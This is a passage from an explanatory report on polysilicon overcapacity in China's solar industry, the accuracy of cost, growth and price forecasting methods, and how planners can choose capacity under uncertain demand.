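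Companies have built too many factories at every step of solar panel production, but the problem usually starts with polysilicon. Its price fell from $475 per kg in 2008 to less than $5 in June 2026, with a severe shortage in between.

### Slow to build and costly to stop

A wafer, cell or panel factory consists largely of machines that a company can often order and install within about a year. A polysilicon plant is a chemical works, where a gas containing silicon usually flows over rods heated to about 1,000 °C and deposits pure silicon on them. Designing, building and starting up such a plant can take two years even in China, according to the market analyst Johannes Bernreuter in *Why the pork cycle has returned to the polysilicon market*. A plant there that can make 100,000 tonnes a year costs about 1.2 billion dollars. If the polysilicon price falls during construction, the company usually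 finishes the plant anyway, because abandoning it would waste the money already spent.

Stopping a finished plant is expensive too. Operators run the equipment around the clock, and after a long shutdown they have to clean it and bring the product back to the required purity. The owners also still have to recover the cost of building the plant. Suppose a plant can make 100,000 tonnes a year and its owners need to recover 1.2 billion dollars over ten years with an 8% return, or 179 million a year. That adds 1.8 dollars to the cost of each kilogram at full output and 5.1 dollars at 35% of full output, so every producer wants to keep its own plant busy and let others cut back.

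### From computer chips to the crash of 2010

Until 2004, most polysilicon went to makers of computer chips. From 1981, its contract price took seven to eight years to go from peak to trough or back. In the 1990s, producers expanded because they expected chip makers to need much more, but the chip industry slumped in 1998 and again after the dotcom bubble burst in 2000. Producers sold the surplus to solar companies, which until then had relied mainly on the chip industry's scrap.

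Producers then became too cautious. They would not expand for solar companies without firm commitments, and solar companies saw no reason to pay in advance while the market price was low. A 2002 scenario by two industry veterans, Hubert Aulich and Friedrich-Wilhelm Schulze, showed solar's demand for polysilicon growing far more slowly than it did. A 1999 study for the European Commission had been more accurate, predicting a shortage towards 2005. The shortage came when Germany improved its solar tariff in 2004 and installations took off.

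Bernreuter writes in pv magazine (2024) that the price of polysilicon peaked at 475 dollars per kg in April 2008. By then, companies had started building polysilicon plants all over China. The number of plants worldwide rose from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010, when the price crashed to 55 dollars per kg.

Producers expected rapid growth and were right, since solar installations grew by an average of 59% a year between 2004 and 2011. But they overlooked how many others were building for the same customers, which earlier sections called competition neglect. The resulting overcapacity, rather than weak demand, caused this crash, in which more than 40 plants closed between late 2010 and early 2013.

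Some of the closures were temporary. Only nine Chinese producers were left at the low point. The government announced import duties in July 2013, and six dormant companies had restarted by the end of the year.

### Building to drive out rivals

From 2012 to 2019, growth in solar installations slowed to an average of 20% a year. Chinese producers, protected by the import duties, kept expanding, and only a surge in solar installations in China in 2017 prevented a severe glut. That year, several leading producers announced new plants, which added more than 200,000 tonnes of capacity in 2018 and 2019.

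The companies building new polysilicon plants knew the market was already oversupplied. Their plants were in regions with very cheap electricity, so they could undercut older ones. In August 2018, Longgen Zhang, then head of the polysilicon producer Daqo, told analysts that two-thirds of China's 300,000 tonnes of capacity would be "wiped out" and replaced. Better forecasts would not have prevented this expansion, because Daqo expected the glut and planned to outlast its rivals.

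The slump was deep, partly because the government had capped solar installations in May 2018. More than a dozen producers dropped out, and the price fell to 6.75 dollars in June 2020. After two weak years, nobody added capacity in 2020. Demand then recovered quickly from the first Covid shock, and by August 2022 the price had risen almost sixfold, to 39 dollars.

### The present glut

High prices attracted 38 new Chinese companies, although expansion by established producers contributed more to the overbuilding. Local governments competed for the new factories with free land, lower taxes and cheap electricity. In March 2022, the Silicon Branch of the China Nonferrous Metals Industry Association, the producers' trade body, warned of overcapacity and a long price collapse. Companies announced a couple of new projects even after prices first crashed in 2023.

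The table compares Bernreuter's 2024 forecast of the 2026 surplus with the Silicon Branch's data for October 2026, published in 东方财富网's *硅业分会：本周多晶硅供给收缩延续 供需关系改善* (2026), and with a capacity estimate that a polysilicon executive gave to 邱 and 王 in *三项能耗能效国标明年起实施 光伏行业落后产能出清“倒计时* (2026).

| | Forecast for 2026, made in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese polysilicon capacity | 4.4 million tonnes a year | About 3.5 million tonnes a year |
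| Wafer production | 1,150 to 1,425 GW | About 660 GW a year at October's pace |
| Polysilicon demand | 2.2 to 2.75 million tonnes | About 1.1 million tonnes a year at October's pace |

October was a slow month, and its figures cover only China, but China makes nearly all wafers. Even Bernreuter's lower demand scenario now looks too high by about a factor of two. Part of the reason is that manufacturers keep using less silicon per panel. In 2023, they needed a quarter as much per gigawatt as in 2006.

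The number of factories still explains more of the glut than overestimated demand does. Even in the optimistic scenario, the world would have needed only 57% of the capacity that Bernreuter expected. Prices collapsed from late 2023, even though installations kept setting records until 2025. This year's fall in China's installations made an existing glut worse.

### How bad are the losses?

Wei counts 22 listed Chinese companies in the core business of making polysilicon, wafers, cells and panels. In the first nine months of 2026 they lost a combined 31.4 billion yuan, or about 4.7 billion dollars, and only three made a profit. Longi, one of the largest, has lost money for 12 quarters in a row.

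Losses shrank at several large companies in the third quarter. The panel maker JinkoSolar lost 290 million yuan, down from 1.73 billion in the second, but its competitor Trina went from a small profit to a loss of 1.67 billion.

Polysilicon plants were expected to run at about 35% of capacity in October (陆, 2026, *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*). They still produced more than their customers needed, and stocks rose to about 587,000 tonnes by the end of the month, or more than six months of demand.

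### Why don't the losing factories close?

A company can report a loss and still take in more cash than it spends. In the third quarter, Tongwei, the largest polysilicon producer, lost 1.64 billion yuan, but its operations brought in 1.92 billion yuan in cash. This is partly because reported losses include a yearly share of the cost of factories it has already built. Selling inventory or paying suppliers later can also raise cash for a while. A factory, like a solar farm, is usually worth more open than closed if it covers its running costs.

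Local support lowers those running costs. If cheap electricity saves a plant 3 yuan per kg, its owner can keep it open at prices 3 yuan lower than an unsupported rival could. A local government that gave away land to attract a factory also has jobs and tax revenue to protect. There is good evidence that officials helped factories get built, but much less on how often they have kept failing ones open.

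Banks also have a reason to wait, because extending a polysilicon company's loan postpones a loss. If they force the company into bankruptcy, they have to sell a specialised plant when there are already too many. Debt rose relative to assets at 17 of the 22 core companies in the third quarter, and five owed more than 80% of what their assets were worth, including Yijing, which owed 109%.

This may not last much longer, because the loans that paid for the last expansion are coming due. Wei reports that the pace of closures will depend on whether companies can renew those loans, and that some analysts expect more companies to exit in the first half of 2027.

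Each producer also has a reason to wait for a rival to close first, because a closure raises the price for all the others. In late 2026, 东方财富网's *硅业分会：综合预计12月国内多晶硅产量将减至8.5万吨左右 环比降幅约3.5%* (2026) reported that only ten Chinese polysilicon companies were still producing. But many idle plants could restart if prices recovered, as some did in 2013.

### Can producers agree on a minimum price?

Chinese producers have tried to hold prices up before. In November 2025, the leading ones were asking 51 to 53 yuan per kg, according to the research company InfoLink (2025). A week later, InfoLink reported that most suppliers still refused to sell below cost, even though stocks were rising. By 24 June 2026, the price had fallen to 31 yuan, or about 4.6 dollars, according to *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026).

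The government then became more involved. New common rules for calculating costs give regulators a basis for policing below-cost sales, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). On 6 August, eight producers with over 90% of China's effective polysilicon capacity pledged not to sell below the cost calculated under these rules. They also agreed to accept inspections and report violations, according to Zhang's *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales* (2026). One signatory was GCL Technology, whose chairman had earlier defended ruthless competition as the source of progress.

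By October, the price had risen to 43 yuan per kg, 39% above its June level, and it stayed there in early November. This is the best evidence that the measures worked, though Tongwei's managers attributed the recovery that began in August to slightly better demand as well as government policy.

But few buyers were paying that price. In early November, only two or three producers a week were signing new orders. Futures contracts have traded far below the market price since the regulator threatened to act against dumping, according to Bernreuter Research's *News on China*. By December, some buyers were getting polysilicon more cheaply through futures traders, and some producers were cutting their prices, the research company TrendForce reported in 东方财富网's *集邦咨询：硅片、电池片跌势加深 终端需求回落加剧产业链价格下行压力* (2026).

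A minimum price tempts producers to undercut it. Suppose a producer spends 30 yuan in cash to make each extra kilogram and the agreed minimum is 43 yuan. Selling an extra kilogram at 40 yuan breaks the pledge but brings in 10 yuan more than the producer spent, which is tempting for a company with loans to repay and a warehouse full of stock. The minimum can therefore hold only if producers also cut output. The same eight companies met privately in Hangzhou on 11 October to discuss such cuts, according to *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026).

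They have since cut output, from 109,500 tonnes in October to 88,100 in November. Stocks were still above 570,000 tonnes in early December, not much lower than the 600,000 that pv magazine had expected for the end of 2025. The Silicon Branch had forecast that November's output would fall 6,000 tonnes short of demand. If the shortfall were that size every month, it would take eight years to use up the stock.

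### What will the energy standards remove?

Three mandatory standards take effect on 1 January 2027. Two limit the energy producers may use to make polysilicon and silicon crystals, and one sets minimum efficiencies for panels and inverters. Unlike the price pledge, these standards could close factories permanently.

The executive who spoke to 邱 and 王 thought the rules might eliminate 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of polysilicon capacity if officials enforce them properly. That would probably be the industry's largest single round of closures. Owners could upgrade their plants instead of closing them, but the executive said bank loans for this would be very hard to get.

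It would still leave about 2.75 million tonnes of capacity. At October's output, the remaining plants would run at just under half of that, below the roughly 70% the executive considered healthy. Less than 2 million tonnes of capacity is in use today, so some of the plants that close may already be idle, and closing those would not reduce current output.

The panel standard may have less effect. TOPCon panels, the most common type, must turn at least 23.2% of sunlight into electricity. A June draft had set the limit at 23.4%, which the brokerage Huatai Securities estimated would eliminate about 328 GW of yearly panel capacity, according to 朱 (2026), in *三项光伏领域强制性国标出炉！标准立门槛，能效定去留*. The leading manufacturers' main products already meet the looser final limit, and these companies can supply the whole market by themselves. The energy specialist Lü Jinbiao doubts that technical standards can remove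 the surplus quickly, because the surplus includes good factories as well as bad ones.

### Who gained from cheap panels?

Of the 99 listed Chinese solar companies that Wei examined, 56 made a profit, including several inverter makers. Makers of solar manufacturing equipment profited from the factory boom, but their earnings are now weakening because polysilicon and wafer companies have stopped expanding.

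Polysilicon producers outside China have some protection from low Chinese prices. US law bans imports containing material from Xinjiang, where the US government suspects forced labour, so some buyers pay extra for polysilicon made outside China. It cost an average of 17 to 18 dollars per kg in November 2025, more than twice the Chinese price.

The main winners were companies and households buying panels. In mid-2026, the lowest bids to supply Chinese solar farms were 0.685 yuan per watt. At that price, the panels for the 100 MW example plant would cost about 9 million of its 60 million euros, although European buyers pay more.

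If manufacturers passed on the whole saving, cheaper polysilicon alone has saved such a plant about 5 million euros since the 2022 peak, which lowers the price it needs by about 2 euros per MWh. With the midday price curve used earlier, developers could profitably build about half a gigawatt more. The excess of factories has therefore encouraged more solar farms, but panels are now such a small part of the total cost that even free ones would not make every site profitable.

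Solar farms also depend little on the manufacturers' losses. A loss of 31.4 billion yuan, spread over roughly 500 GW of panels (about nine months of production at October's pace), is 0.06 yuan per watt. If panel prices rose by that much, the example plant would need only about 0.3 euros more per MWh.

Most of what buyers gained came from losses by the manufacturers' shareholders and lenders. But the money spent on idle factories was wasted. At 1.2 billion dollars per 100,000 tonnes, the more than 1.5 million tonnes of unused polysilicon capacity would have cost about 18 billion dollars to build. Solar farm owners who bought panels in 2022 also lost out to newer, cheaper farms.

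## Which forecasting methods make smaller errors?

A method can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so researchers test it on data they did not use to fit it. In a hindcast, they pick an earlier year, such as 2010, fit the method to only the data available then, and compare its forecasts with what happened next. They repeat this from many starting years.

A forecast's error is also hard to judge without a simple rule to compare it with. If BNEF's latest figure is right, its December 2025 forecast of solar additions in 2026 was 93 GW too high, and using its 2025 count as the forecast for 2026 would have been 99 GW too high. The expert forecast was therefore only 6 GW closer, although a single year is a weak test.

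### Scoring a range

Investors need a range as well as a single number, and the pinball loss scores one point in that range. Suppose a forecaster expects the outcome $y$ to fall below $q$ with probability $\alpha$. The loss is

$$\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

For a P90, $\alpha$ is 0.1. The example plant's P90 is 159,000 MWh, so the loss is 0.1 × 6,000 = 600 if the plant produces 165,000 MWh and 0.9 × 6,000 = 5,400 if it produces 153,000 MWh. The shortfall is weighted more heavily because output should rarely fall below the P90.

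The score also penalises excessive caution. Suppose the plant produces 170,000 MWh in each of nine years and 155,000 in the tenth. A P90 of 159,000 has an average loss of 1,350, while a very cautious 140,000 has an average loss of 2,850. An optimistic 175,000 has the largest average loss, 5,850.

Forecasters score the whole range with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the average pinball loss over all values of $\alpha$. The score is low only when the range is narrow and close to the actual value.

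### Forecasting cost from experience

Wright's law relates a product's cost to how much of it the world has made:

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-w}$$

$C_0$ and $X_0$ are today's cost and cumulative production, and $C$ is the cost when cumulative production reaches $X$. The learning rate is $1-2^{-w}$, so a $w$ of 0.32 gives a rate of 20%. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 0.8, so two doublings bring it to 64% of today's cost.

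The main alternative to Wright's law is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two laws give almost the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate and that the two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

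The choice between Wright's law and a constant yearly fall in cost matters more once growth slows. The world had about 3,000 GW of solar at the end of 2025. If it adds 600 GW a year, roughly what the IEA expects, the total will double by the end of 2030 and again by the end of 2040. With a 20% learning rate, Wright's law gives a 2040 cost of 64% of today's, while a steady fall of 10% a year gives 21%.

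### How large are the errors in cost forecasts?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the fixed-percentage rule on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They estimated each trend from just five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. In the simplest version of their theory, the average squared error, measured in logarithms, grows roughly in proportion to

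$$h + \frac{h^2}{m}$$

where $h$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from random shocks that add up over time, and the second from misjudging the trend. For a forecast 20 years ahead, five past changes give 20 + 80 = 100, while the 33 available for solar panels give 20 + 12 = 32. A longer record therefore helps a great deal.

Real errors grew in this pattern, but the average squared error was about twice as large as the simple version of the theory predicted. The theory matched the data once Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next. The table applies their full formula to solar panels, and each range has about a two-in-three chance of containing the actual price.

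| Years ahead | Range around the median forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% lower to 16% higher |
| 5 | 38% lower to 60% higher |
| 10 | about half to double |
| 17 | about a third to nearly triple |

Panels cost 82 US cents per watt in 2013. The formula gives a median of 22 cents for 2026, with a 95% range from 4 cents to $1.25. The lowest Chinese bids in mid-2026 were about 10 cents, which is within the range even after adjusting for inflation. But the range is so wide that almost any plausible price would have fallen within it, and those bids came during a glut in which many manufacturers were losing money.

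The hindcasts were also slightly easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. Even without these technologies, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied a version of Wright's law with error ranges to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers. In hindcasts, most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. But the hindcasts used the capacity that the world actually built, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

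For comparison, Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from the large economic models used in climate policy. The average projected fall in the cost of building solar between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, and the largest was under 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a cost of 100 in 2010 would have fallen to 77 by 2020, but it actually fell to about 20. Many of these models set a minimum cost for solar, and real costs have repeatedly fallen below it.

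### Forecasting costs country by country

A developer needs to know the cost in a particular country, which can differ greatly from the world average. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast each part of the levelised cost separately. They treat panel prices as global. Other building costs, such as inverters, labour and permits, vary more by country, but they found that each country's gap from the world average shrinks by about 15% a year. At that rate, if these costs are 50% above average today, they should be about 20% above average in five years.

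Baumgärtner and Farmer fitted their models to five-year windows and tested them on later years. For forecasts two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and actual gaps from the world average was 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. For solar, they also compared four ways of forecasting the non-panel costs. Three had similar errors. The fourth, which gave each country its own learning rate, had the largest errors because a short record can make a temporary fluctuation look like a trend.

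A model with one world trend had a better CRPS than one with separate national paths at every horizon beyond one year. The errors in the single-number forecasts did not show this difference because both models had similar central forecasts. The national version scored worse because its ranges were unnecessarily wide.

The 42 countries in these comparisons provide only about as much information as five independent countries would, because their solar costs move together so closely. The detailed solar model performed about as well as a simple learning curve. Rebuilding a country's levelised cost from national averages adds an error of roughly 9%, even after excluding the most extreme cases.

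Starting with current data may matter more than the choice of model. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their median forecast of solar costs in 2040 with the costs in a large set of climate scenarios, and found that 85% of the scenario costs were higher. When they corrected the starting costs for the United States, the share fell to 25%.

Their median forecast for solar in 2050 is $8 per MWh if costs keep falling at a constant rate, or $12 to $15 under Wright's law with slower growth. They consider slower growth unavoidable, because at current growth rates wind and solar would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036.

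### Why falling costs do not forecast profit

Falling costs help new plants but hurt older ones, as described in the section on cannibalisation. If competition from cheaper new plants lowers the capture price by 3% a year, the example plant would need a starting price of about 44 euros per MWh to earn the same return as it would at a constant 32.7 euros.

A cost forecast also leaves midday prices unknown, so learning curves are most useful for forecasting what future rivals will need to earn.

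### Forecasting growth from other countries

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Forecasters often use the logistic curve:

$$\text{share} = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

$L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the year of fastest growth. Early data give almost no information about the ceiling. On this curve, the share's yearly growth rate is $k(1-\text{share}/L)$. When solar has a 1% share of electricity, its growth rate is 95% of $k$ if the ceiling is 20%, and 98% of $k$ if the ceiling is 60%. Ordinary variation in weather and policy easily hides that difference.

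*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, *Nature Energy*, 2026) uses evidence from countries where growth is further along. The researchers discard each country's erratic early years, which for solar typically end at a share of about 1%. They then simulate 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries that go through one or two waves of growth. They train a machine-learning model on these worlds to relate incomplete national records to later global growth, then apply it to the real records.

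The table shows their hindcasts of the world's electricity mix in 2023, using data up to 2015:

| Method | Solar share | Onshore wind share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | 12% | 13% |
| One logistic curve for the world | 1.5% | 5% |
| Model based on national experience | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Actual | 5.3% | 7% |

The new model was much more accurate than either simple curve. It also tracked growth better than the IEA's scenarios from the same years, and did well for nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. But Jakhmola and colleagues kept the version of the model that performed best for each technology, so it may be somewhat less accurate in real use.

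Forecasts that assumed constant growth did badly here, although the forecast of 32% a year described earlier stayed close for nearly a decade. Their accuracy depends heavily on the growth rate and period the forecaster chooses.

The model's median forecast is that solar will supply 12.3% of world electricity in 2030 and 21% in 2050. The 90% range for 2050 runs from 10% to 47%, which is too wide for a developer to determine how much capacity to expect.

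### How saturation breaks growth curves

Forecasters who fit a curve before growth slows can miss the slowdown entirely, and those who fit one just afterwards can treat a pause as the end of growth. Jakhmola and colleagues found that wind or solar growth in several countries, including China and Australia, sped up again after an apparent peak. New policies often triggered this acceleration.

*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 112,086 home solar installations up to May 2024 and estimated a ceiling of 118,600, only 6% higher. The curve fitted the past data very well, but that does not show that installations will level off there. Cheaper batteries or a new subsidy could persuade many households that had shown no interest to install solar.

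China now has the same problem on a much larger scale. A logistic curve fitted to its installations through 2026 could put the ceiling not far above today's capacity. That ceiling would be right if low midday prices persist, but much too low if storage and new demand revive construction.

### Price forecasts that let rivals respond

Many price forecasts fix future solar capacity in advance, for example by using a government target. The forecaster then calculates the resulting price without checking whether anyone would build that much at that price. The Polish wind farm's loss of 40% of its cost, described earlier, came from such a forecast, which assumed that capacity would grow by a fixed 10% a year. Unsubsidised developers who foresaw such losses would stop building long before capacity reached the assumed level.

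A forecast with entry makes capacity part of the answer:

1. Start with existing plants and those almost certain to open.
2. Estimate hourly prices and the return that one more plant would earn over its life.
3. If the return is above what investors require, add capacity, allowing for the lead time. If it is below, add none.
4. Repeat until one more plant would earn exactly the required return.

The two methods can give very different estimates of the benefit of new demand. On the midday price curve used throughout, 10 GW of solar gives a price of 40 euros per MWh. Suppose new data centres add 3 GW of midday demand. If the forecast holds solar at 10 GW, the price rises to 52 euros and the example plant looks very profitable. If it allows for entry, developers build until there are 14.8 GW and the price falls to 32.7 euros, exactly what a new plant needs. Existing owners benefit from the extra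 demand only until the new plants open.

Halting construction does not raise a low price the way new plants lower a high one, because existing plants keep running. If developers have already built 15 GW and demand has not grown, the price stays at 20 euros even after new building stops. A cautious forecast therefore uses either the price implied by existing and committed plants or the price that new plants will need, whichever is lower. The price that new plants need drops as building costs fall.

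This method also has weaknesses. It needs forecasts of demand, building costs and the return investors will require. It also assumes that developers stop at the right point, but in the cobweb example they built far past it. Where a government sets the volume through subsidised auctions, it makes sense for forecasters to fix that part of capacity in advance.

Few old long-range price forecasts are public, so there is little evidence on which approach has been more accurate. The argument for modelling market entry is that it rules out futures in which investors keep building when they know they will lose money, or ignore high profits for decades.

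### Weighting the pipeline

Lists of planned projects are more useful than long-run growth curves for forecasting the next few years. Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts based on individual projects are usually more accurate than their own at horizons under five years. But developers abandon many projects, so a forecaster should multiply each project's capacity by its chance of completion.

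That chance has been low in the US. Before connecting to the grid, a project joins a queue while the grid operator studies which upgrades the connection would need. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) combines the queues of more than 50 grid operators. Only about 13% of the capacity that entered between 2000 and 2019 reached operation, and developers withdrew 77%, according to the online summary *US Interconnection Queue Status (2026)*. At the end of 2024, the queues held 956 GW of solar. If 13% of that reached operation, about 124 GW would be built.

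Even that may be too high for solar, because the 13% covers all technologies. The data company Interconnection.fyi reports in *Queues Are Healing* (2026) that gas projects are completed at much higher rates than solar, storage and wind projects.

Completion rates should also depend on a project's stage. Suppose a market has 8 GW of solar running and the following pipeline, with rates chosen for illustration:

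| Stage | Capacity | Chance of completion | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 1 GW | 95% | 0.95 GW |
| Grid agreement signed | 3 GW | 50% | 1.5 GW |
| Early application | 10 GW | 10% | 1.0 GW |

The expected addition is 3.45 GW, which gives a midday price of about 34 euros. A developer who counts only plants under construction would forecast 44 euros, while one who counts all 14 GW would forecast zero or below and might reject a good project.

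The expected figure still needs a range, because the same events affect many projects at once. If cheap loans raise the middle group's completion rate to 80%, developers build 2.4 GW from that group. If a tax credit expires and the rate falls to 20%, they build 0.6 GW. The midday price differs by about 7 euros between these cases. The US Solar Energy Industries Association's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026) estimates that permitting problems alone affect 30% of the early-stage pipeline.

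Past completion rates may also be a poor guide to today's queue. Reforms that took effect in most US regions in 2024 pushed out speculative projects, and developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. That is about a third of the roughly 2,300 GW waiting at the end of 2024. If none of the withdrawn projects would have been completed, a 13% completion rate for the original queue becomes about 19% for the rest.

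Long queues can cause good projects to fail. The typical time from application to operation has risen from under two years for plants built between 2000 and 2007 to more than four. Berkeley Lab researchers warned that the backlog could lower completion rates, as PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* reported. Forecasters therefore need to update completion rates regularly and separate them by technology and stage. Most projects that will compete beyond the first few years have not yet applied, so forecasters have to estimate entry instead of relying on queue data.

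### Can machine learning predict prices years ahead?

Researchers have mostly tested machine-learning price forecasts at horizons of hours or days, especially for the day-ahead auction. Good results at those horizons are little evidence that the same methods can predict a solar farm's income in 2040. Long-range forecasts are also harder to test, because 20 years provide only two separate tests of a ten-year forecast, while one year provides 365 tests of a day-ahead forecast.

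The market also changes in ways that past data don't show. A random forest, a common machine-learning method, predicts by averaging past outcomes. One trained directly on Spanish prices up to 2019, before Spain had negative prices, could never predict a negative price, no matter how much solar capacity developers added.

Simulated data might make up for the shortage of real data. Jakhmola and colleagues' growth model also uses random forests, but they trained it on thousands of simulated worlds, and its hindcast of solar's share was close eight years ahead. Forecasters could train a price model on simulated markets in the same way. Its accuracy would depend on whether the simulated developers respond to prices, and to each other, as real ones do.

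## How should planners choose capacity when forecasts may be wrong?

Governments and utilities have to choose how much solar capacity to build, even though better forecasting methods rarely narrow the range enough to settle the question. The best choice depends on what building too much or too little would cost and on whether planners can change the plan later, so it may differ from the forecast.

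### Why the average forecast can be the wrong target

Suppose a power system will need either 10 or 20 GW of new capacity, with equal probability. Each surplus gigawatt costs 30 million euros a year, and each missing one costs 60 million because the operator has to burn expensive fuel or cut off customers.

If a system is equally likely to need 10 GW or 20 GW, the average forecast is 15 GW, which will be wrong in either case. Building 15 GW leads to a surplus costing 150 million euros a year if the system needs 10 GW, and a shortage costing 300 million if it needs 20 GW, for an average of 225 million. Building 20 GW leads to a surplus costing 300 million if the system needs 10 GW and no surplus or shortage if it needs 20 GW, for an average of 150 million.

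A general rule comes from considering one more unit of capacity. Let $s$ be the yearly cost of a surplus gigawatt and $m$ the cost of a missing one. If the planner has already built $x$ GW, another gigawatt costs $s$ if the system turns out not to need it and saves $m$ if it does. It is worth building as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected cost, so the planner stops when

$$\Pr(\text{need} \le x) = \frac{m}{m+s}$$

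Here the ratio is 60/90, so the planner should cover the need with a probability of at least two thirds. Any capacity from 10 GW to just under 20 GW covers it with a probability of only one half, so the planner should build 20 GW. If every need between 10 and 20 GW were equally likely, the best capacity would be 16.7 GW. The costs follow the same pattern as the pinball loss in the previous section, with $\alpha$ equal to two thirds.

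Some surplus can therefore be right. Half the time, a planner who builds 20 GW ends up with 10 GW too much and wastes 300 million euros a year. Building 20 GW still had the lowest expected cost on the information available, even if it looks like a mistake afterwards. With these costs, that holds whenever the chance of needing 20 GW is above one third.

The two-to-one ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost suits plants needed to prevent blackouts, but solar's ratio can be lower. One gigawatt of the example plant from the first section costs 55.6 million euros a year and produces 1.7 million MWh. If the system can use none of that output, the full 55.6 million is wasted. If the gigawatt is needed but not built, other plants burn fuel instead. At 80 euros per MWh, that fuel costs 136 million euros, or 80 million more than the solar plant would have cost. The shortage cost is then 59% of the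 two costs combined, and the planner should still build 20 GW. With fuel at 50 euros per MWh, the shortage costs only 29 million, its share falls to 35%, and 10 GW is the better choice. A real surplus costs less than 55.6 million because the system can usually use part of the output.

In stochastic planning, planners choose the plan with the lowest average cost across several weighted scenarios. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016), found that four of 12 large western US utilities used some form of it in plans filed in the mid-2000s. These four mostly used probabilities to test a plan's risk rather than to choose how much to build. Across all 12, changing the assumed growth in demand usually altered costs far more than switching between mixes of power plants, though the utilities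 had put much of their effort into comparing the mixes.

### Planning without probabilities

Planners may not trust any probabilities. They can instead look at regret, which is how much more a decision costs than the best decision would have cost in hindsight. In the example, the right amount of capacity has no surplus or shortage cost, so the regret is simply the cost of the error. Building $x$ GW has a regret of $30(x-10)$ million euros if the system needs 10 GW and $60(20-x)$ million if it needs 20. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

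$$30(x-10) = 60(20-x), \quad\text{so}\quad x \approx 16.7$$

| Decision | Yearly cost if 10 GW is needed | Yearly cost if 20 GW is needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 10 GW | 0 | 600 million euros | 300 million euros |
| Build 15 GW | 150 million euros | 300 million euros | 225 million euros |
| Build 16.7 GW | 200 million euros | 200 million euros | 200 million euros |
| Build 20 GW | 300 million euros | 0 | 150 million euros |

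The 16.7 GW plan costs 50 million euros more a year on average than building 20 GW, but it lowers the worst outcome from 300 million to 200 million euros. That can be sensible for a planner who could not survive the worst case.

The regret rule ignores probabilities, which can be expensive when there is good evidence about them. If the system had a 90% chance of needing only 10 GW, building 10 GW would cost an average of 60 million euros a year. Under the regret rule, the planner would still build 16.7 GW, at an average of 200 million. The result also depends on which scenarios the planner includes. Adding a remote possibility of 30 GW raises it to 23.3 GW, so anyone who can add an extreme scenario can change the plan.

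Minimising the largest regret is one form of robust planning, which looks for decisions that work acceptably across many possible futures. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* applies robust planning to government policy. Burton, Nijsse and Salter trained a fast statistical approximation of a 71-region power model to test policies in thousands of futures with different costs, demand and construction times. Worldwide, the pace of cannibalisation and delays in construction and grid connection created more uncertainty than regional price policies did, even when those policies included a reversal of US support. In India, policy packages that partly phased out other generation were more likely to reach their goals than packages that didn't, although long lead times remained an obstacle. The model compares technologies mainly by levelised cost,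 so it may not account for investors who stay away because they expect low capture prices.

### Building in steps

The planner in the example could also build 10 GW now, since the system needs at least that much, and decide on the rest later. Suppose the true need becomes clear after two years and the planner can then complete the second 10 GW immediately. If the system needs 20 GW, it is 10 GW short for two years, which costs 1.2 billion euros. If it needs only 10 GW, there is no cost. The average cost is 600 million euros, or 30 million a year over 20 years, a fifth of the cost of building 20 GW at once.

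Waiting works so well because a shortage lasts two years, whereas a surplus lasts 20. Economists call the right to decide later a real option, by analogy with a financial option to buy a share. In this example, a perfect forecast before construction would save the full 150 million euros a year, and the option to wait saves four fifths of that.

The result depends heavily on lead time. If the second 10 GW takes another four years to permit, connect and build, the shortage lasts six years and the average cost rises to 90 million euros a year. If the shortage lasts ten years, waiting costs as much as building 20 GW at the start. Planners can shorten the delay by securing land, permits and grid connections for the second stage in advance. Cutting the shortage from six years to three would save an average of 45 million euros a year, so this preparation is worth at most that much.

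The calculation also assumes that the planner learns the truth. If the evidence after two years is right only 80% of the time, some planners will complete the second stage needlessly and others will wrongly leave it out, and the average cost will rise from 30 to 111 million euros a year. If the evidence is right less than about 70% of the time, the planner should build 20 GW immediately. The calculation leaves out interest and changes in building costs. Discounting at 6% raises the cost of waiting to about 48 million euros a year, because the shortage comes early. Falling panel prices would make waiting more attractive.

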